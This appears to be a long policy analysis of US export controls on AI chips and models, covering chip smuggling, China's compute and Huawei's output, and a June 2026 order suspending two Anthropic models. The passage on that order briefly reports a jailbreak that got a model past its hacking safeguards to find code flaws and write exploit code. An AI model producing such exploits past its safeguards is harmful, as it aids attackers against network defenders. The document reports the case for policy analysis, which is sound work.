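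Supporters reply that restricted buyers get less compute for their money. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each, while Epoch AI's figures for other cases imply a normal price of about $25,000. Paying double halves the compute a company gets for its money, which adds about four months to its lag under the simple formula that relates lag to compute. However, the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

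By the same formula, adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to a base of 1.2 million raises China's compute by about 55% and shortens its lag by roughly two to three months. The lower and upper bounds give one month and five months. These figures may be too high, because many dealers sell chips by the dozen or the hundred, and chips scattered among many buyers are of little use for one large training run. On this evidence, smuggling has weakened the controls considerably but has not cancelled them.

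The supporters' argument is much weaker for subsidiaries and rented compute. Those customers could use the newest chips openly, without paying a smuggler. Better policing would not have stopped them, since the rules either allowed what they did or were unclear about it. Renting is still riskier for the customer than owning chips, because a government can order a data centre in Malaysia to drop a Chinese customer but cannot recover a chip that is already in Shenzhen.

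Stopping chips from reaching barred users also hurts some countries that Washington wants as partners. In November 2026, with new American chip controls looming, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Many of those projects presumably had nothing to do with China.

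## What chip controls have done to China's computing power and models

Chip controls could affect China in three ways, which people often confuse. They could reduce the computing power Chinese companies have, hold back China's ability to make its own chips, and make Chinese AI models worse than they would otherwise be. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but at parity with China in AI models. That slightly overstates China's position in models, since its best open-weight models trail by some months. Still, China is much further behind in chips than in models.

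### How much computing power China has

Published estimates of China's computing power seem to disagree. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI chips, measured by computing power, at just over 5% at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is about 14% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

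Both can be right, because they count different things. The table adds up ChinaTalk's components one at a time.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
| Huawei's chips | 701,000 | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese makers' chips | 204,000 | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1.82 million | 9% |
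| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's 5% counts only legal imports and Huawei's chips, so it matches the table's running total after those are added. This is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI. The 10% share of compute since 2022 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* comes from customs records and includes chips that China makes itself, so it is closest to the table's total before rented chips are added.

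The estimate for rented chips is the weakest. ChinaTalk built it from known clusters, mainly one in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and Oracle, then scaled it up to allow for undiscovered ones. None of the four big American cloud companies would say how much of its computing serves Chinese firms. ChinaTalk also doubted that Chinese developers could use distant chips for large training runs, because of signal delays. One reader objected, with good reason, that chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so their distance from China hardly matters. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a likelier obstacle.

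There are two rough checks on the totals. A companion article worked backwards from the computing needed to train and serve China's models and reached nearly the same 2.8 million. The same reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. If officials meant 16-bit arithmetic, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the table's 1.82 million for chips inside China.

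The true number could still be much higher. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as lower-bound estimates, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, that is roughly a million H100s. This is more than twice ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling, though it covers most of an additional year.

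China's computing power is growing quickly, but its share of the world's is probably shrinking. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, adding about two-thirds to the compute that Chinese firms legally owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, more than all the AI compute in the world at the start of the year. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and at most 6% at the extremes of the estimate.

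Chinese compute is also spread thinly, which matters for training large models. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus could be running 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000, based on how much heat the rooftop cooling units counted in satellite pictures could remove. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the United States, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, well short of what Colossus 2 has now.

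### What Chinese factories can make

Controls on chipmaking equipment have probably had a larger effect than controls on chips. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship China its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. So SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

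SMIC's costs and yields are trade secrets, so the public figures come from press reports and are fairly old. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for its most advanced processes. In February 2025 the newspaper reported that close to 40% of Huawei's AI chips came out working, up from about 20% a year earlier.

Huawei's newest design makes more sense in light of these numbers. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, has two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950, its 2026 chip, has two of about 400. A bigger die is more likely to contain a defect, and in the simplest model the share of working dies is

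yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If 40% of the 665-millimetre dies work, then 58% of the 400-millimetre ones should. Huawei gets more working chips from each silicon wafer, but each chip is weaker. The Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter constraint for now. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks abroad before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows that few of the chips use Chinese-made memory.

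| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and half use memory too slow for some of the most demanding work. Much of Huawei's earlier output depended on foreign silicon too. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. At two dies a chip, that is enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs. Huawei's rapid growth up to 2025 therefore owed a good deal to gaps in the controls, and it is weaker evidence of what SMIC can make than the sales figures suggest.

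If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Nvidia would therefore produce almost 200 times as much compute in total. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should have expanded enough to cut Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times. But Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, so its advantage per gigabyte rises to 9 times, and it still produces about 100 times as much compute. Even in Epoch AI's very optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces only 12 to 18% of the compute that Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

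Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In December 2025 McGuire included a deliberately aggressive scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 AI chips that year, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later concluded that Huawei had made about that many. Somala and Bye (2026) point out in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the company has also brought parts of its roadmap forward. In *Escape Velocity*, the technology consultancy Futurum Group expects China's AI chip industry to stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028. A country can stop needing foreign chips for most purposes while its own remain years behind the best, so this forecast could hold even if Huawei still trails Nvidia.

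China's chip industry does not lack money. King's College London describes a new state venture fund of about $138 billion for AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. Shares in CXMT, China's largest memory maker, rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and will probably have the largest share of the Chinese market. Huawei's share has risen partly because Washington stopped Nvidia, the leading competitor, from selling the H20 there.

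### Would Chinese models be better without the controls?

The size of China's lag behind American models cannot show whether chip controls have worked, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done if they had been free to buy any chip. A short lag might mean that the controls have failed, or that Chinese developers are very good and would have caught up or gone ahead with more chips.

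China's former share of Nvidia's sales allows a rough guess at how much compute it has lost. McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese customers bought even 20% of what Nvidia ships in 2026, they would get the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about five times Huawei's output.

That guess is probably too high, because Chinese companies have less to spend. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. McGuire notes that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in data centres as their Chinese competitors, and blames the chip shortage for the difference. But companies with a tenth of the revenue would presumably have invested less anyway, so the controls can explain only part of the gap.

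Developers' statements are better evidence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, including in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. These statements are fairly credible because they help American advocates of the controls, which DeepSeek would like to see lifted, although they also give the company an excuse for any model that disappoints.

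Limits on service, such as Moonshot's decision to stop taking subscribers after it launched Kimi K3, also show a shortage of computing power, though not necessarily one caused by chip controls. A sudden rush of customers can overwhelm any developer, and American developers also complain that they cannot get enough chips. It would be stronger evidence of the controls' effect if Chinese companies limited their services far more often, or for longer, than American companies with similar numbers of users, but nobody seems to have collected that data.

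The clearest evidence comes from attempts to train models on Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. In May 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open models, checked the published details of its 4,000 most-downloaded models and found only one well-known developer, Zhipu, that disclosed training on Ascend chips. But developers don't have to disclose which chips they used, and some have reasons not to.

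Then, in June 2026, the Chinese delivery company Meituan announced that it had trained a large model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, the fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. It trained on about 35 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per active parameter per token:

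6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 chips of the type probably used would need about 33 days for the training run, allowing for idle time and breakdowns. The claim is plausible, although Meituan did not publish the actual duration or failure rate. LongCat shows that a very large training run on Chinese hardware is possible. It performs roughly as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so it does not show that such a run can produce a model that competes with the best American ones.

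Cunningham also estimated that replacing one Nvidia GB300 takes three to five Huawei chips for running a finished model and eight to ten for training a frontier model. According to a leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng told investors that the figure for running a model was four. Training requires more chips because it depends more on raw arithmetic and because one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others. A cluster of 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for the final training run of a model like Kimi K3, while the same number of GB300s could in theory finish it in five days.

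Forty-four extra days would matter little if a laboratory trained only one model, but the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model. The rest goes on experiments with designs and data, and a laboratory short of chips has to run fewer of them or wait longer for the results. Copying what has worked for others can make up some of the difference, so the controls may do more to stop China taking the lead than to stop it following closely.

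In November 2026, Washington and the American laboratories moved against smuggled chips, rented computing and distillation all at once, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. This will make it hard to tell how much of any later change in Chinese models was due to chips and how much to distillation. If those models fall further behind in 2027, advocates of chip controls will nonetheless take it as proof that the controls work.

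### What studies of companies have found

Economists have more data on companies than on models. In a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total. The suppliers also lost bank lending, profits and jobs. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some whom the controls did not cover, and showed no sign of moving their supply chains to the United States or its allies.

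This is good evidence that export controls hurt American companies and separate the American and Chinese economies more than the rules require. It does not show how the controls affected China's capabilities, and it covers export controls in general, not just those on AI chips.

A study of thirty semiconductor companies found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and had more patents. This fits the theory that pressure stimulates innovation, but the sample is small. Beijing was also heavily subsidizing the industry during those years, and Chinese officials have long rewarded companies for patents, so patent counts may be a poor measure of chip quality. Research spending also rises when a company has to reinvent a part it used to buy, even if the new part is worse.

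### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

The main argument against the controls is that they give Huawei a captive market. Chinese developers who would have bought from Nvidia now buy Ascend chips, and their money and complaints help Huawei improve. Nvidia's software improved partly because the best AI laboratories kept finding faults in it, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit in the same way. A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei had a commercial interest in saying so, and its output since then does not support the claim.

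McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, replies that a captive market is of limited use to a company that can't make enough chips to serve it. The equipment controls matter a great deal here because they prevent SMIC and CXMT from using revenue from the extra demand to buy the best foreign machines, so the two firms' limited capacity restricts how much of that demand can be met.

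Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and in 2026 it discouraged companies from buying H200s that Washington was willing to sell. McGuire sees China's refusal of American chips as a negotiating tactic. Either way, American policy is not the only reason China is switching to domestic chips, so lifting the controls would not end the switch. The controls have probably sped it up, because private companies such as DeepSeek clearly prefer Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects that preference to last for some years.

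Critics also worry that the controls hurt American companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in November 2025 that complete separation from the Chinese market would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year and force deep cuts in research. That loss would be serious in a normal market, but Nvidia can barely meet American demand at present, so it can usually sell the chips barred from China to American buyers. The critics' argument will become stronger if the AI boom slows and Nvidia has chips to spare.

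Other sceptics accept that the controls hurt but expect the effect to fade as Chinese developers adapt their models to the hardware they have. LongCat's designers, for example, moved part of the work from calculation to memory and split the training across chips in six different ways. Cunningham concludes that the controls raise costs and shape how Chinese companies build models, but have less and less effect on whether they can build them at all. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, similarly argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Both conclusions are compatible with supporting the controls as a way to delay China.

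How long the delay lasts depends on Chinese factories as well as American rules. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese firms by 2030 under two policies. It compares a looser policy, in which Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, with strict enforcement and an end to H200 sales.

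| US compute as a multiple of China's, 2030 | Looser policy | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| China's chipmaking expands successfully | 3 | 5 |
| China's chipmaking expands slowly | 5 | 17 |

If Chinese chipmaking does badly, strict enforcement more than triples the gap, which the simple lag formula would translate into about seven extra months, compared with only about three if chipmaking does well. Strict enforcement of chip controls therefore has the most effect when the controls on chipmaking equipment are also working. The two sets of controls could also work against each other, since Rhodium's dovish camp expects tighter controls to push China towards the successful expansion of its chipmaking.

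Large legal chip sales to China would matter at least as much as any of this. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce annually until 2028 or 2029. That many H200s would have more than three times the computing power of all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. So far, Beijing's reluctance to approve the chips has helped limit these sales.

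### The Chinese military

In October 2022, BIS justified its new chip controls mainly by the danger that China would use advanced chips for weapons and military decision-making. Almost all the evidence since then is about commercial AI. The evidence on China's armed forces suggests they need few chips compared with companies and have little trouble getting them.

*Silicon Twist* (2022), a CSET study of about 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020, identified only 97 individual AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. The records leave out secret purchases, and the study predates the boom in large language models, so the real number was surely higher and must have grown since. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal found that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had bought American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, although it had been under US export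 restrictions since 1997. Many of these were ordinary chips that dealers sold openly in China. C4ADS similarly traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and institutes.

Even a much larger military programme would use only a small part of China's computing power. One per cent of the 1.82 million H100-equivalents in the country is about 18,000. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so 18,000 would be enough for almost nine such clusters. The Chinese government could reserve them for the armed forces and let companies bear the shortage. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued similarly in 2025 that China's military did not need American chips because the country already had plenty of computing power. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but these figures support it.

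Denying the military enough chips for its own projects is therefore unrealistic. The controls could still affect it indirectly, because armed forces use the AI their country's companies develop. In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in Chinese military procurement records. If the controls leave DeepSeek's next model six months behind, the military's version will probably be behind too, unless the military finds a better open-weight model elsewhere.

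Chip controls would most affect military work that needs many copies of a large model running at once, such as searching intercepted messages or probing thousands of networks for weaknesses. Renting chips abroad is much less useful for this work, because an army is unlikely to send secret material to a data centre in Malaysia. The army therefore depends on chips inside China, and it might want far more of them in a crisis than in peacetime. Controls on AI data-centre chips hardly matter for drones and missiles, which run small models on small chips.

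No public study has measured the controls' effect on what the Chinese military can do, though American intelligence agencies may know more. Without such a measurement, the military case for the controls rests on the assumption that slowing China's whole AI industry, which has commercial costs, also slows its military.

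## Export controls on AI models

Controlling an AI model is different from controlling a chip. One leak can defeat a control on a model's weights, and publishing the weights usually ends it. But most people who use a leading American model never hold its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can cut them off at any time, which no exporter can do with a chip it has sold. As Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, users abroad can access a capability without the technology crossing the border.

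### What a government could control

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, stored in a file. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, created a classification number for them, ECCN 4E091. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about ten times the training compute of Meituan's LongCat 2.0. The rule excluded open-weight models because, as Reddie notes, nobody can contain a file once it is public. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, so each better open release would have shrunk the category. The Trump administration dropped 4E091 with the rest of the rule in May 2025, so it is unknown how well the control would have worked.

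Even if fully enforced, 4E091 would have done little to restrict foreign customers, because the weights stay on the developer's servers when a customer sends a request. It could have affected foreign employees in the United States through the rule on deemed exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warns that a control of this kind could bar some of the researchers a company needs to fix its safety problems. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70%. This share overstates how many people such a control would affect, because the rules do not treat citizens and permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born.

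A government could also try to control a model's outputs. US export rules cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some answers from a model, such as working attack code. In practice, the developer would have to do the filtering. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. But a programmer trying to repair a flaw may ask the same question as a hacker trying to exploit it. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which stops more attacks but also frustrates more programmers.

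Algorithms and training data are harder to control, because general-purpose ones are unlikely to meet the Wassenaar Arrangement's tests for software and technology. The Wassenaar definition of technical data mentions "models", and SIPRI suggests that it could conceivably include trained AI models. But the same word has been in the American rules since at least 1996, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so its drafters probably did not have today's AI models in mind.

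Many arms manufacturers collect their own training data, which makes the data's purpose easier to establish. But a general-purpose model sold off the shelf may end up in a weapon without meeting the criteria for export control. Catch-all controls fill part of this gap. According to SIPRI, they can cover unlisted software meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. China and Russia are under no such embargo and can each veto one, so any wider military control depends on national rules.

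SIPRI proposes new control list entries for particularly sensitive systems, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would also help classify the underlying data and models. It accepts that controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, the United States first used export controls to restrict access to a running model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

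On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The department calls this an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials have regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but never so broadly.

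Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including businesses whose staff were all American. Its older models stayed online. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised affected companies to search their own software for tools that called the models automatically.

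On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of "trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5. The permission included foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The letter left the controls on Fable in place. On the same day OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without a formal order. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable was back online worldwide on 1 July.

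The government never published a full explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the letter had not needed the interdepartmental review that licence applications get. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave more detail. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might copy its abilities.

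Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that in tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company argued that applying such a standard to everyone would block nearly all new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it used a transparent process set out in law.

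These results weaken the government's case, though Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a product to protect. They show that the flaws described in the report were easy to find, but they are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have got out of Fable with more work on the same technique. The government's handling also invited suspicion. It reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and it was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February.

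### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The letter relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about such users, but finds no precedent for using the power against all foreigners worldwide.

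It is harder to tell whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreign customer sends Fable a request. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the existing rules mostly suggest it does not. An export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology, which must reveal something about the technology itself. A Fable user sees an answer but not the weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, which also makes it hard to treat answers nobody has requested yet as exports.

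The government could reply that distillation turns access into a slow release of the technology. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, but the rules still do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering on a large scale.

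Two other facts count against the government. The BIS opinions that left rented computing uncontrolled also applied to remote use of cloud software, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be less necessary if BIS already had that power, although Congress sometimes passes laws to resolve legal doubt.

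No court ruled on the question before the order ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, according to HSF Kramer (2026). The remote-access rule of November 2026 also leaves the question open, because it requires licences for the chips in a data centre, not for the use of a model.

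### What 18 days can show

The order showed that the US government can cut off a hosted model within hours, faster and more completely than chip controls have ever worked. But the shutdown also cut off every American customer, so it is a poor test of a control meant for foreigners.

A version of the control that Anthropic could have kept in place would have needed nationality checks, which would probably have worked worst against the people it most needed to stop. If distillers could open thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic alleged, an intelligence service could presumably obtain a false American identity. The checks would have cut off an honest engineer in Toronto but might not have stopped a Chinese hacker with a stolen passport scan.

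Nobody has shown that the order denied an adversary anything. Both models had been out for three days before the shutdown, and the abilities in the Amazon report were available elsewhere. The order also lasted only eighteen days, while open-weight models trail closed ones by months. By December, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 in British tests, so an order left in force might have kept this level of skill scarce for about six months. It might have done so for longer if Moonshot's progress depended on copying American models, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

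The order worked better as leverage. Within 18 days Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government wider early access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended work already under way, so the order doesn't account for all of it. Other developers noticed the order too. An executive order of 2 June had asked them to voluntarily show the government new frontier models before release. When a congressman asked Kessler how BIS could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal".

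However, CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer networks, although it was meant to stop attackers. Most defenders lost access to Fable for the whole period, and the partial exemption of 26 June did not help those in allied countries.

### Allies lose access too

Neither letter made an exception for allied governments. British users lost access to Fable along with everyone else, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards before release. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

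Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis afterwards. It never cut Europe off, but the possibility helped persuade European governments to pay for their own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its system and China built a new one, and the three together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access are even less credible for AI, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders as well as to their home government.

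The comparison with Galileo helps explain why allies want an alternative, but it is a weaker guide to whether they will get one. Galileo offered its first services only in December 2016, and Europe had other reasons to build it, such as work for its space industry. A navigation satellite also stays useful for ten years or more, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months, so a European rival to Fable would need a successor almost as soon as it was finished. Most phones now use both Galileo and GPS, which suggests that a worried ally may add a second supplier without leaving the first.

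The options open to an ally vary enormously in cost. These are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates.

| What a government pays for | Cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight or licensed models on domestic servers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Adapting an open model to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign developers |
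| Testing models and training specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Relying on systems that nobody at home can judge |
| Training a frontier model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027 | Dependence at the frontier, until the next generation |

Few allies can repeatedly afford what the last row of the table describes. The European Union plans four or five large computing sites with about 100,000 imported chips each, while Colossus 2 alone has some 550,000 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of sovereign AI projects in which about 70% had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that avoids American models by buying American chips still depends on Washington, though chips already in its data centres are much harder to take away than a subscription to a model.

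Cheaper models are enough for many purposes, such as sorting through security logs, deciding which flaws to repair first and reviewing code. Defenders with a year-old model will struggle mainly against attackers who have a current one.

### Do such orders push allies towards China?

Several American critics argue that the June order drove customers to Chinese models, which anyone can download and no government can then switch off. Graylin and Rosenwasser make the most detailed case. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the shutdown, and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models.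 Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

This evidence shows that sellers saw an opportunity, but it is weak evidence that the order changed what buyers did. A large model can't be trained in a day, so the order can have affected only how Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 and perhaps when it released it. OpenRouter's customers shop around, often on price, and most of the growth probably came before June. The United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, another of the examples, was built on Qwen in 2025, before the order. Better evidence would be a list of allied governments or large firms that cancelled American contracts in the second half of 2026 and named the shutdown as the reason. Nobody seems to have published such a list.

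Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that turning to the Chinese AI industry would leave Europe with a deeper dependence that would be harder to contest. This argument is strong against renting a model from a Chinese company but weaker against downloading one, because a government can run the weights on its own servers under its own law. It would still depend on China for the next version, and it would have to check the model for hidden faults and weak safeguards.

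Washington might object to this alternative as well. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the administration to defend continued access. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement in favour of open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country's American subscription and its Chinese fallback might both depend on American decisions. The United States cannot easily delete model files in Paris or Tokyo, but it could put pressure on the companies that host them.

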